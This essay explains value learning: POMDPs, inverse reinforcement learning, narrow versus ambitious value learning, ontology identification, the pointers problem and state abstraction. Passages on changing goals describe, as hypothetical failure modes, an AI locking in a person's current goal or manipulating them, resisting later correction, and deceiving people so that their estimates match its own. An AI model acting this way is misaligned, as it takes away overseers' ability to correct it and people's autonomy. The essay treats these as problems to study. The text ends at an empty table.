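# Learning a world model in which instrumental preferences can be stated, and why the choice of representation matters for value learning

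## Background: world models, and wanting something as a means

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from their behaviour, choices or statements, usually so that a machine can help. Suppose an AI assistant that manages a household's shopping finds a tin of cocoa powder on the latest receipt. Hardly anyone wants cocoa powder for its own sake. The shopper may be planning a cake for Saturday's party or hot drinks for the week, or may have heard that cocoa is good for the heart. Each of these reasons would explain the purchase, but if the party is cancelled, a shopper who bought the cocoa for hot drinks still needs it and one who bought it for the cake does not. An assistant that stores only "likes cocoa powder" can't distinguish these two shoppers, so it will be wrong about one of them.

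*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar puzzle. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream while an assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. But she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a healthier ice cream would suit her better.

Whether a person chose something as a means to something else depends on what they think it leads to, so the choice alone doesn't settle the question. These beliefs are part of the person's *world model*, which is whatever an agent uses to predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. A world model needs a vocabulary, usually called an *ontology*, which is the set of states, variables and transition rules in which the agent describes the world.

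### States, observations and beliefs

The standard formal description of an agent in a world it cannot fully see is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from six parts:

- a set $S$ of world states;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
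- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the immediate reward the agent can expect for taking $a$ in $s$;
- a set $\Omega$ of observations;
- an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Removing the reward from a Markov decision process and adding a probability distribution over starting states gives a description of how the world works that doesn't mention what anyone wants. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor uses this description as the formal definition of an ontology in *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*.

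A small example comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A vacuum cleaner moves between two squares, A and B. Its actions are Left, Right and Suck. Suck cleans the square the machine is in, and clean squares stay clean. Left and Right move the machine unless the move would take it outside the two squares. A state records the machine's location and whether each square is dirty, so there are eight states. The sensors detect only the machine's location and whether there is dirt there. We can add a person who steers the machine from another room and sees only the sensor readings.

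| Sensor reading | States it leaves open (location, square A, square B) |
|---|---|
| A, dirty | (A, dirty, dirty) or (A, dirty, clean) |
| A, clean | (A, clean, dirty) or (A, clean, clean) |
| B, dirty | (B, dirty, dirty) or (B, clean, dirty) |
| B, clean | (B, dirty, clean) or (B, clean, clean) |

Each reading fits two states, because it doesn't cover the other square. The operator therefore has to keep a *belief state*, a probability for each of the eight states. Suppose the machine starts in A and each square is dirty with probability one half. The first reading is "A, dirty", so the operator assigns probability one half to (A, dirty, dirty) and one half to (A, dirty, clean). After Suck, (A, clean, dirty) and (A, clean, clean) each have probability one half. The operator then presses Right, reads "B, dirty", and is certain of (B, clean, dirty). As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, an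 agent with a correctly computed belief state gains nothing by also remembering its past actions and observations.

Pressing Right both moved the machine and revealed the state of B. A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information, so it can represent wanting to find something out in the same way as wanting to change something.

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a world model that an agent infers and never directly observes, such as the plan to bake a cake in the shopping assistant's model. The dirt in the far square is not a latent variable in this sense, because it is hidden only until the machine gets there.

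### Reward, value and two kinds of preference

A world history is a sequence of states, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, and a utility function assigns a number to each whole history. This is a very general way to state what someone wants, but the number can depend only on what the states record. For example, if the eight possible states record only location and dirt, a utility function over their histories can't express an operator's dislike of the machine's noise.

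Many utility functions simply add up a score for each moment. *Intelligent Agents* proposes one point for each clean square at each time step. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later points count for less, the utility of a history is

$$U(s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where $R(s)$ is the number of clean squares in state $s$. The chapter also considers paying for the amount of dirt collected, and rejects it. A machine could earn the most by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Collecting dirt is a means to a clean floor, and a score for the means goes on paying out when the end has dropped from view.

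*Reward* scores a state in itself. *Value* scores a state by the rewards expected from it onward. The Bellman equation ties the two together, and for rewards that depend only on the state it reads

$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s').$$

In words, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, provided the agent chooses the best action. (When the agent cannot see the state, the same reasoning applies to belief states.)

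With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both squares clean, the operator collects two points at every step forever, for a discounted sum of 20. If only B is dirty and the machine is in B, the operator gets one point now and the floor is clean from the next step, so the value is $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$. If only B is dirty and the machine is in A, it has to move first, so the value is $1 + 0.9 \times 19 = 18.1$. These two states have the same reward, because reward doesn't depend on the machine's location, but the operator still has reason to prefer the machine in B, by a margin of 0.9. If the suction fails, so that Suck does nothing, both states are worth 10 and the preference disappears, even though the reward function is unchanged.

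A *terminal* preference is for something for its own sake, and it appears in the reward. An *instrumental* preference is for something because of what the person expects it to lead to. It appears as a difference in value between states that their own rewards do not explain, and it partly depends on the transition function. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, says that one can usually assess terminal value at a single event, whereas instrumental value depends on the event's real or expected future. It adds that instrumental values do not sum to anything meaningful. In the vacuum world, for example, adding one state's value of 18.1 to the next state's 19 counts the same clean floor twice.

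Instrumental preferences also change with beliefs, sometimes instantly. People do not usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate once they know that the chocolate is gone, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, even though they like chocolate as much as before.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Planning works out what to do from a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring a reward from somebody's behaviour, usually on the assumption that the behaviour was close to optimal. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) credit Russell with introducing the method in 1998, and note that control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s. Engineers have since applied it to robots, self-driving cars and route-finding in Google Maps.

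The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, begins with a prior probability $p(r)$ for each candidate reward function $r$. Given a record $D$ of states and the actions a person took in them, Bayes' rule yields

$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}.$$

The likelihood $p(D \mid r)$ needs a model of how people act on a reward. The common choice makes better actions exponentially more probable:

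$$p(D \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best action. The person chooses almost at random when $\beta$ is near zero and rarely makes mistakes when it is high.

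The vacuum world gives an example of the rule. The machine is in A, only B is dirty, and the operator presses Right. A learner that can see the full state considers two rewards, equally probable at the start: one point per clean square, or one point for every step the machine spends in B. With $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, Right has probability 0.97 under the first and 0.98 under the second, so the learner's probabilities barely change. Next the operator presses Suck. Someone who wants a clean floor does this with probability 0.99, but the probability is only 0.50 for someone who just wants the machine in B, because Suck and Right both keep it there. The learner's probability for the clean-floor reward rises to 0.66. With both squares clean, the operator presses Left. This loses no reward for someone who wants a clean floor, who does it with probability one third. It does lose reward for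 someone who wants the machine in B, who does it with probability about 0.006. The learner's probability for the clean-floor reward rises to 0.99.

This operator wanted the machine in B only while B was dirty, and the learner could find that out because its states recorded dirt. If they had recorded only location, the clean-floor reward would not have been among the learner's hypotheses. The learner would have had to fit a score for each location to a person who goes right and then left, and attribute the mismatch to error.

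More data would not help, because the formula works on a state space that somebody has already chosen. Bajgar and colleagues state the assumption openly: the learner starts out knowing every part of the decision process except the reward and, possibly, the transition function. (Even then, they note, several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, however many demonstrations the learner has.)

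The dynamics are usually given in advance too. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds the transition probabilities fixed, so they are a constant factor in the likelihood and cancel out of the posterior. The learner still needs them to calculate $Q^*$, so the method in effect assumes that the person predicts the consequences of actions just as the learner's model does. Some methods relax this assumption. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) infers the reward together with the expert's internal model of the dynamics, so the expert may be wrong about what an action will do. But the reward and the internal model are both functions of the same states and actions, which must be specified before inference starts.

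### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Researchers differ on how much of a person's preferences a machine should try to learn. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour and having an AI maximise it. The motive is that people are unlikely to write a good specification just by thinking hard, and small errors in one can have bad results.

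In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasts this aim with a more modest one, treating the two as ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died, or to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. Over months and years, it might pursue subgoals quite different from the person's own if it judged that these served the person's real aims better. At the narrow end, the system learns the subgoals and instrumental preferences the person has now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new problems. It may correct mistakes, but only ones the person would recognise as mistakes.

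Christiano thinks the ambitious aim has a natural theoretical appeal but is very hard. It requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against others', and judgments about population ethics and unforeseen technologies. He doubts that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of these cases, and writes that it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

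He argues for the narrow aim mainly on the grounds that some instrumental goals are very broad. People want to remain in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, to acquire resources and influence, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. A system that had learned these goals could pursue them with all its ingenuity. It would not necessarily lose out to less scrupulous competitors, and what it gained would stay under human control. Control is useful for almost any ultimate aim, so a system can learn this goal correctly without knowing what the person will eventually use that control for. The system can also keep asking its users questions as circumstances change, so it need not settle every strange case in advance.

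He gives two further reasons. First, a system that understands someone's short-term objectives could help that person deliberate with fewer errors, and the outcome of that deliberation might serve as a definition of the person's values. Second, people with capable assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, in which case help with short-term goals could be all they need.

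Christiano says it is not clear, however, that anything short of ambitious value learning will be enough. A sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use those plans, which goes far beyond correcting errors a person can easily recognise. He still concludes that researchers have dismissed narrow value learning too quickly. He expects that having it would make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, though he admits that nobody understands the relationship very well. These arguments are about systems that did not exist when he wrote, and the central one holds only if the machine learns a robust version of a concept like "meaningful control".

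The distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning may also be less sharp than the names suggest. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that many human values are instrumental to more basic values, much as actions are instrumental to values. If so, narrow and ambitious learners follow the same chain of reasons but differ in how far they try to follow it.

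Either way, the learner has to be able to represent what it finds. An appointment on Tuesday is easy to represent because calendar software already has a state for it. Control is harder, because no sensor measures it and whether a person has it depends partly on what would happen if that person objected. In the discussion under Taylor's post, a commenter wrote that the closely related preference for autonomy "probably doesn't have a simple or natural definition in any reasonable ontology". The commenter also thought a system might not need a definition, since any model good enough to reproduce human behaviour would already reflect the preference. Taylor agreed with much of this but still wanted some explanation of why the model's hypothesis space would include the preference at all.

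Bayes' rule cannot supply that story, because it only moves probability among rewards that the learner can already express. Taylor considers expressing them in either the person's ontology or the machine's. Before any inference begins, we therefore need to know what vocabulary someone could use to write down preferences like these, and how a machine could learn them.

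## Conceptual arguments: whose ontology should the preferences be stated in?

### A goal written for carbon atoms

The ontology in which someone states a preference may turn out to be wrong. *Ontology identification* is the problem of making a goal refer to the same things in the world when the system's representation differs from the designer's, or changes. The usual illustration is the diamond maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The thought experiment also gives the AI unlimited computing power, so any failure must have another cause.

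One design lets the machine consider every computer program that might be producing its sensory data, and favour those that predict the data best. AIXI, a theoretical agent, works roughly like this. The machine would predict very well, but its designer couldn't tell it to make diamonds. The best programs might contain detailed simulations of the world, but in unknown formats, and there is no general way to find the carbon atoms in them. The designer could only write a goal about the predicted data, such as seeing pictures of diamonds on a webcam, and the machine could achieve that by taking over the webcam.

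Another design fixes the format in advance. Suppose the designer knows atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and allows only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. If the machine's experiments then reveal nuclei and quantum effects, none of its hypotheses can describe the universe directly. The simplest one that still fits the data is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what appears on the webcam. The machine would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the classical universe that this hypothesis places around the computer. The utility function would give real diamonds no value, since they contain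 no type-6 objects.

A sensible person would conclude from the same discovery that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, but it is hard to state a general rule that produces this reaction. The new physics also raises questions that didn't arise under the old definition, such as whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The same difficulty arises with human categories. For example, how much we should care about chimpanzees depends partly on how we extend the category "person" to minds that have only some of the parts of a human mind.

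A machine could run into this problem just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds, since that would also change its ontology. This is likely to happen much sooner than a discovery of new physics.

The diamond maximizer wants diamond for its own sake, so only the reference of "diamond" has to survive the change in ontology. A preference for a means also depends on a transition rule. A glazier who wants a diamond for cutting glass, for example, relies on the rule connecting diamonds with cut glass. If the new physics included a cheaper crystal that cuts equally well, the glazier would prefer it, but a system that had carried over only "wants diamond" would keep supplying diamonds.

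### The person's ontology or the machine's

This problem also arises in Taylor's sketch of a value learner, in which an AI sees a person's observations and actions and tries to infer the person's utility function over world histories. Those histories can come from the person's ontology, $\Omega_H$, which the AI doesn't know, or from its own, $\Omega_{AI}$, which it does.

Stating the preferences in the AI's ontology is convenient because there is nothing to translate. Taylor points out that inverse reinforcement learning does this by default, since it doesn't distinguish between the AI's ontology and the human's. But people act on their own picture of the world. Someone who knows no quantum physics may get a calculation wrong that the AI would get right. The AI then has to conclude either that the person wanted the result of the wrong calculation or that they made an error.

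The vacuum cleaner from the previous section shows how the first conclusion comes about. A learner that began with even odds between the clean-floor reward and the reward for time spent in B gave the clean-floor reward a probability of 0.66 after the operator pressed Right and then Suck. Suppose that the suction has failed, and that the learner knows this but the operator does not. Suppose also that the learner assumes the operator plans with the learner's own, correct model. In that model, no button affects the cleanliness of the floor, so someone who wants a clean floor would press each of the three buttons with probability one third. Someone who wants the machine in B would still press Right with probability 0.98 and then Suck with probability 0.50. The learner's probability for the clean-floor reward therefore falls to 0.19. If the operator decides that the dirt is stubborn and presses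 Suck three more times, the learner treats these attempts to clean as further evidence against the clean-floor reward, and its probability falls to about 0.06.

A better model of human error could avoid this, but Taylor argues that it would have to be quite complex, describing both the person's ontology and how goals in that ontology relate to goals in the AI's. Without this description, the AI learns the wrong values, but including it means taking on the whole difficulty of working in the person's ontology.

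Taylor therefore pursues the other option. The AI starts with a joint prior over the person's ontology and the person's utility function, together with a model of how people behave given both. It has more to infer and no more data to infer it from, so the person's behaviour will leave the ontology as well as the utility function underdetermined. (Researchers have since tried to infer people's mistaken models in small experiments, which a later section describes.)

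### Three ways to plan

If the AI has nevertheless worked out the person's ontology, utility function and way of behaving, it could simply imitate the person. Taylor doesn't find this very interesting by itself, though it may be useful as part of other designs.

The AI could also search for plans that look good in the person's ontology. This uses the AI's greater ability to search but not its greater ability to predict. Taylor's example is Boolean satisfiability, the puzzle of choosing true or false for each variable so that a long logical formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find, but a person can check that a proposed one works. The disadvantage is that the AI inherits the person's mistakes. If the operator doesn't know that the suction has failed, the AI would drive the vacuum cleaner to B and press Suck.

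The remaining method translates the utility function. An *ontology map* $\phi$ takes each history in the AI's ontology to a probability distribution over histories in the person's, according to how well they represent it. The AI then scores a history $\omega$ of its own by the average score of its translations:

$$U_{AI}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_H(\phi(\omega))\right].$$

Taylor mentions de Blanc's method for building such a map, which is covered with the theorems in a later section. Translation is the only one of the three methods that uses the AI's full power, because the AI plans with its own predictions and uses the person's ontology only to score the results.

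Taylor is quite pessimistic about it, because the translator would have to be extremely powerful and reliable, and handle abstract concepts as well as dirt and diamonds. If the AI manipulates somebody, for instance, the translation has to be a history in which that person has lost some autonomy, even if nothing in the AI's ontology corresponds to autonomy. Any uncertainty about the right map also becomes uncertainty about what the person wants.

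The search for good plans makes translation errors even more dangerous. Suppose an AI considers a million plans, of which ten are excellent and the rest are bad. Its translator is right 99.9 percent of the time, but any bad plan it mistranslates looks excellent. About a thousand bad plans will share the top score with the ten excellent ones, and an AI that picks at random among the top scorers will choose a bad plan about 99 times out of 100. These numbers are invented, and a real translator's errors would not be randomly distributed. But whenever excellent plans are much rarer than translation errors, the AI can end up choosing bad plans almost every time, even if its translator rarely makes mistakes.

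An AI that knows its translator is fallible could be more cautious. Averaging the candidate utility functions isn't enough, because they have no common scale and one with large values would dominate the others. Taylor thinks some variant of minimax might work, in which the AI picks the plan whose worst score across the candidates is highest. A commenter suggested bargaining among imaginary agents, each with one of the candidate utility functions. Both approaches would still need a good translator. Taylor also doubts that any of the models in the sketch would do anything useful with superhuman intelligence, and the most powerful of them would also require "essentially solving cognitive science".

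### Goals at different levels, and goals that change

Taylor thinks a utility function in the person's ontology can't express truly terminal goals, because it is only as good as the concepts it uses. People would have to clarify those concepts and form preferences about the new ones to find out what they would want from the universe as it really is, and that is a philosophical task. The AI therefore learns some level of instrumental goal from behaviour, and which level depends on the assumed model of behaviour.

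Suppose someone spends an afternoon on a job application. An AI that models people as breaking a goal into subgoals and then pursuing those will tend to infer the higher goal, "get a job". An AI that models people as pursuing their goals directly will tend to infer "fill in this form". Both goals fit the afternoon equally well. But if the employer withdraws the vacancy, an assistant that learned the first goal would look for other openings, while one that learned the second would finish the form.

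Subgoals are also temporary. People stop wanting to fill in a form once they have sent it, so the inferred utility function has to change over time. The natural rule is for the AI to pursue whatever the person's utility function is at that moment, but this gives the AI a reason to prevent the function from changing. At three o'clock, it can foresee that the person may want something else by four, and that it will then stop working on the form. That would be a loss according to the three o'clock goal, so the AI has a reason to fix its present goal in place, or to influence the person so that the goal never changes.

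In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski compares two compromises. An AI that always serves the person as they are now has little to gain from manipulation, but its goals will be as inconsistent over time as the person's. An AI that serves the person as they were when it was switched on has a stable goal, but it may resist the person's later attempts to correct it.

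Taylor suggests that the person's other preferences might solve this problem. Most people want to stay free to change their minds, and so would object to a machine that held them to their current goals. The same preference could explain why someone would study moral philosophy even though it might change their moral views, which would be bad by their present views. Taylor imagines that each state in the person's ontology contains an "autonomy" field, which records how much autonomy the person has. A plan that locks in the current goal would lead to states with low autonomy and score badly. If this worked, human values could rest on a series of instrumental goals, without any terminal goals. Judging by their goals at each moment, the person would normally trust the goals that come next.

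This protects the person only if the translator, the part of the scheme Taylor trusts least, fills in the autonomy field correctly. Taylor concedes that autonomy seems complex and difficult to learn.

### Objections from the discussion of Taylor's sketch

The commenter whose doubts about defining autonomy appeared in the previous section also had a broader objection, concerning what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The problem is to find any reasonable representation of what a person wants, even an approximate one, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any possible series of observations. Christiano thinks this problem remains wide open.

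The hard part is deciding which parts of the table are mistakes. Researchers normally judge a model by its accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces what that person would do. To do better than the person, the AI needs a criterion other than accuracy for deciding which behaviour to discard. Christiano adds that people are not rational agents plus random noise. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what researchers are looking for.

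Taylor's scheme partly solves this problem, because it attributes some of a person's mistakes to their faulty picture of the world. The commenter replied that goal inference is "probably just ill-posed/incoherent" and that researchers should avoid any approach that depends on it. The known ways of avoiding it define everything in terms of human behaviour, so they avoid ontology identification as well. A credible solution to goal inference would also deal with mistaken ontologies, so the commenter saw little reason to work on ontology identification separately in either case.

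Taylor mostly agreed with the second half of this but gave two reasons for carrying on. First, a limited form of ontology identification would be useful for concrete physical tasks, such as making diamonds, that don't require inferring human values. Second, Taylor saw few promising ways to work on goal inference directly. But the exchange moved Taylor towards approaches that avoid ontology identification. The most promising seemed to be a version of the second planning method, which would search for plans that look good to the person, using the AI's predictions but not its internal representation.

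The commenter was also more hopeful about imitation and planning in the person's ontology than about translation. Both work well only if people can build world models as good as the AI's. But people who could do that could probably also plan as well as the AI, so imitation would be enough.

They also disagreed about what a richer ontology would look like. Taylor's formal ontology has a single level, and Taylor wanted one with several, in which a concept like "diamond" could still apply after new physics was discovered. The commenter doubted that this would capture much of human knowledge, because nobody represents or understands facts about their dog in terms of physical data and the laws of physics, even though the facts follow from them. Taylor thought that a small number of researchers might produce useful models for things like diamond within a few years, and asked whether this was where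 they disagreed.

The commenter thought that a system needs no definition of autonomy, because people don't lock their current goals in place, so preferences that correctly explain their short-term behaviour won't lock those goals in either. Taylor first replied that this would hold for a system that only predicts behaviour, but not for one that uses the model's internal representation. The commenter answered that even the second kind of system uses the representation only to predict what the person would prefer in unfamiliar situations. Taylor accepted this and came to see autonomy as a special case of carrying abstract preferences over to new situations. The remaining reason to study autonomy separately was that a simple version might serve as a model for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction from its users.

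The commenter's argument is convincing for open threats to autonomy. People often turn down offers that would limit their future choices, and a model that failed to predict this would be a poor one. The argument is weaker for manipulation, because people can't refuse manipulation they don't notice, so their recorded behaviour will contain few refusals to learn from. The commenter didn't think learning from behaviour would be easy either, and expected mostly "bad news" about which concepts transfer robustly between very different domains.

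### The pointers problem

There is another limit to what behaviour can show, which John Wentworth describes in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). To keep human irrationality out of the picture, Wentworth replaces the person with an ideal agent. Its world model is a causal network of variables $X$, and it chooses the action $A$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid do(A)\right],$$

its expected utility if it takes that action. Most of the variables are latent. Human eyes receive light, but people care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer. They also care about the true state of these things and not about their own estimates. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never find out. Wentworth's other example is paying to have one's name engraved on a spacecraft that then leaves the solar system. The customer would be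 unhappy if the company had left the name off, but would never know.

An agent like this doesn't have to work out its total utility to make a decision. If $u(X) = \sum_i f_i(X_i)$ and the decision affects only $X_3$, it only needs to compare $f_3(X_3)$ under each option. This is why a person can care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. But we can't infer how much they care from the person's choices, because none of those choices predictably affect the stranger. Even perfect data on a perfectly rational agent would not determine this part of the utility function.

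Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of the worlds has a genocide in a distant country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as high as the others. If they do show it, probably in photographs of news reports, the person ranks the world low, and the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It would then have learned to improve the person's estimate of the world instead of the world itself, which is what the person cares about.

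To do better, the AI has to know what the person's latent variables refer to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, which is to work out what things in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in this agent's model, and what it would mean for them to correspond. Some latent variables correspond to nothing. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, though ghosts don't exist. An AI that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person's utility function takes as inputs. Wentworth exempts AI that purely imitates people from this problem, which fits what the commenter told Taylor, but thinks such AI has serious problems of its own because the people it imitates have serious problems.

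Wentworth thinks that many latent variables have real counterparts. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one, so "tree" refers to a pattern that exists outside human heads. It is less clear that this helps with a variable like autonomy, which depends on how a particular person would react to things that may never happen.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Wentworth's essay, thought the question was important but not very novel, since de Blanc had described a similar one for a single agent whose ontology changes. She thought the essay mainly overlooked that people learn. A person has something more like a prior over many world models than a single fixed one, and the utility function has to make sense for all of them. In her sketch, the person has a basic ontology that leaves much about the world open,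 and each detailed hypothesis comes with an interpretation, a map from its own states to the basic ones. The person can then care about latent variables without knowing in advance which hypothesis is true. Her reward functions for this setting appear with the theorems in a later section.

Kosoy thinks the AI should use the person's prior as well as their utility function, so that running the AI makes sense from the person's point of view. But if the person already acts almost optimally given that prior, it is not obvious how the AI could do better. She answers that the AI can have different ways of observing and acting from the person's. For example, it could have access to a programmable computer, which would in effect let it consider more hypotheses than the person can.

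### Ghosts, incense and depression

How much trouble a missing variable causes depends on what the person would do on learning that it was missing. Demski separates several cases by adding detail to the ghost example. If someone merely wishes ghosts well and there are none, nobody has to do anything. But if the person's whole morality rests on pleasing their ancestors' ghosts, including their reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives, learning that ghosts don't exist would matter a great deal. An AI could still cope if the person's beliefs already included what they would value in a world without ghosts. Kosoy's model fits this case well, because it requires the utility function to apply to every hypothesis the person considers.

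The hardest case is a person who has some reaction to the news but wouldn't trust it. They might keep their old values and drop only the explanation. They might drop everything the ghosts had justified and be left with things like physical pleasure and beauty. Or they might try to work out which values they would have held anyway. Demski thinks such a person needs philosophical help, and sees this as the essence of the ontology mismatch problem. One reader objected that minds like this are contrived. If only a few of a person's values depend on ghosts, the rest will guide their actions much as before. That seems right for ghosts, but it is less reassuring for concepts that most of a person's wants depend on, such as autonomy.

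Another commenter on Demski's essay considered a person who lights incense for the ghosts. The incense is a means to an end, like the cocoa powder in the shopping assistant's records. But an AI whose ontology contains no ghosts cannot represent that end, so it will have to explain the behaviour in some other way, perhaps as conformity to local custom or a liking for incense. The commenter thought some of these explanations might be partly right. If they are wrong, the AI treats an instrumental preference as a terminal one because its ontology lacks a variable, and it will keep supplying incense even if the person stops believing in ghosts.

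Depression is a more realistic example. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on. Demski reports that many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI could grasp this more detailed picture but people could not, and the AI's model therefore had no variable for depression. The AI should not try to convince people that their depression is cured, and it should not fall back on their cruder model, which would make it less effective.

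Wentworth would look for the best translation between the two models. Demski considers this close but not quite right, partly because there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. He suggests starting from what people believe about the AI. Someone can trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for research on depression to judge their depression better than they can, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, an AI should use models that people have reason to think track the things they care about. Its estimates should agree with the truth as people conceive of it, rather than with people's own estimates, because the AI could make those agree by deceiving people.

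This means the AI doesn't have to share the person's ontology, but the person has the difficult task of checking the AI's record. People can check a psychiatrist's record because some of the psychiatrist's patients get better in ways anyone can see. It is much less clear what record they could check for an AI's estimate of how much autonomy its users have.

### The state space as part of what people value

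So far, a person's values have been treated as separate from the ontology in which they are stated. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), the philosopher Sara Aronowitz questions this separation. Reinforcement learning would look for an agent's values in the expected value of its actions or the reward of outcomes. Aronowitz argues that identifying values with either is incomplete, because the state space, the way an agent divides up the possibilities, is also part of the basis of valuing.

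For example, one of two flatmates might notice only whether the kitchen is clean, while the other also notices whose turn it was to clean it. Fairness can matter to the second flatmate, but the first flatmate's state space cannot represent it, just as the vacuum cleaner's states could not represent a dislike of noise. Keeping track of turns arguably already shows a concern for fairness, even before we assign numbers to the second flatmate's preferences.

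*What's a good ontology?* (2015) goes further and says that changing your ontology generally changes your values. Nobody can prioritize civil rights without believing they exist, and nobody could want to explore space before learning that there was anywhere to go. The second example is weaker. Someone who had always loved exploring and then learned about other planets may only have found a new means to an old end, which would change their instrumental preferences but not their terminal ones. Civil rights are harder to explain this way, because the older vocabulary may have had no term for the end they serve.

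If Aronowitz is right, Taylor's choice between two ontologies affects more than notation. An AI would lose some of what a person values by merging states that the person distinguishes, even if it translated every score correctly.

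## Formal requirements: what a representation must keep for means to be told apart

No model can record everything, so every model must merge some states. A natural rule is to merge two states whenever the person likes them equally well in themselves. An ontology built this way can express all of the person's terminal preferences, but it may be too coarse to express the instrumental ones.

### Cocoa and cake

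Take the shopper who wants to bake a cake, and suppose the kitchen has only three possible states: *nothing*, *cocoa* and *cake*. Shopping leads from nothing to cocoa, and baking leads from cocoa to cake. Each takes one step, and baking without cocoa changes nothing. The cake has a reward of 1 and ends the story, the other two states have a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Working backwards from the cake gives

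$$V(\text{cake}) = 1, \quad V(\text{cocoa}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9, \quad V(\text{nothing}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81.$$

The shopper therefore prefers cocoa to nothing by 0.09, although neither has any reward. Grouping the states by reward merges *nothing* and *cocoa* into a single state, "no cake". We can still say that the shopper prefers cake to no cake, but not that they prefer cocoa to nothing, because a single state has a single value. The coarse model also predicts badly, because baking in the "no cake" state sometimes produces a cake and sometimes doesn't, and no variable in the model explains the difference.

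Now suppose a shop starts delivering finished cakes, which arrive one step after the order. The value of *nothing* rises to 0.9 and the value of *cocoa* stays at 0.9. The preference for cocoa disappears although the reward for cake is unchanged, just as the operator's preference for square B disappeared when the suction failed.

A reader of Christiano's essay on narrow value learning asked how a learner would find out about a change like this, such as dollars no longer buying anything. Another participant answered that by default it wouldn't. To revise the preference without new data from the person, a learner has to represent both the end and the rule that connects the means to it.

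Real shoppers may be slow to revise their preferences too. *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused* compares human values to genes. Evolution selects later genes for compatibility with earlier ones, which makes the earlier ones hard to replace. Similarly, people develop strategies for satisfying their early values, and those strategies become hard to change as others develop around them. Someone who has baked every Saturday for years may keep buying cocoa long after the deliveries begin. The calculation above assumes a shopper who replans immediately, so a learner may observe a different preference.

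### Five ways to group states

A *state abstraction* groups detailed states and treats each group as a single state. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the many earlier proposals into one scheme. Their *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises the scheme and lists five kinds of abstraction by what each preserves. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to instrumental preferences.

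| States share a group only if they agree on | What the groups can then express |
|---|---|
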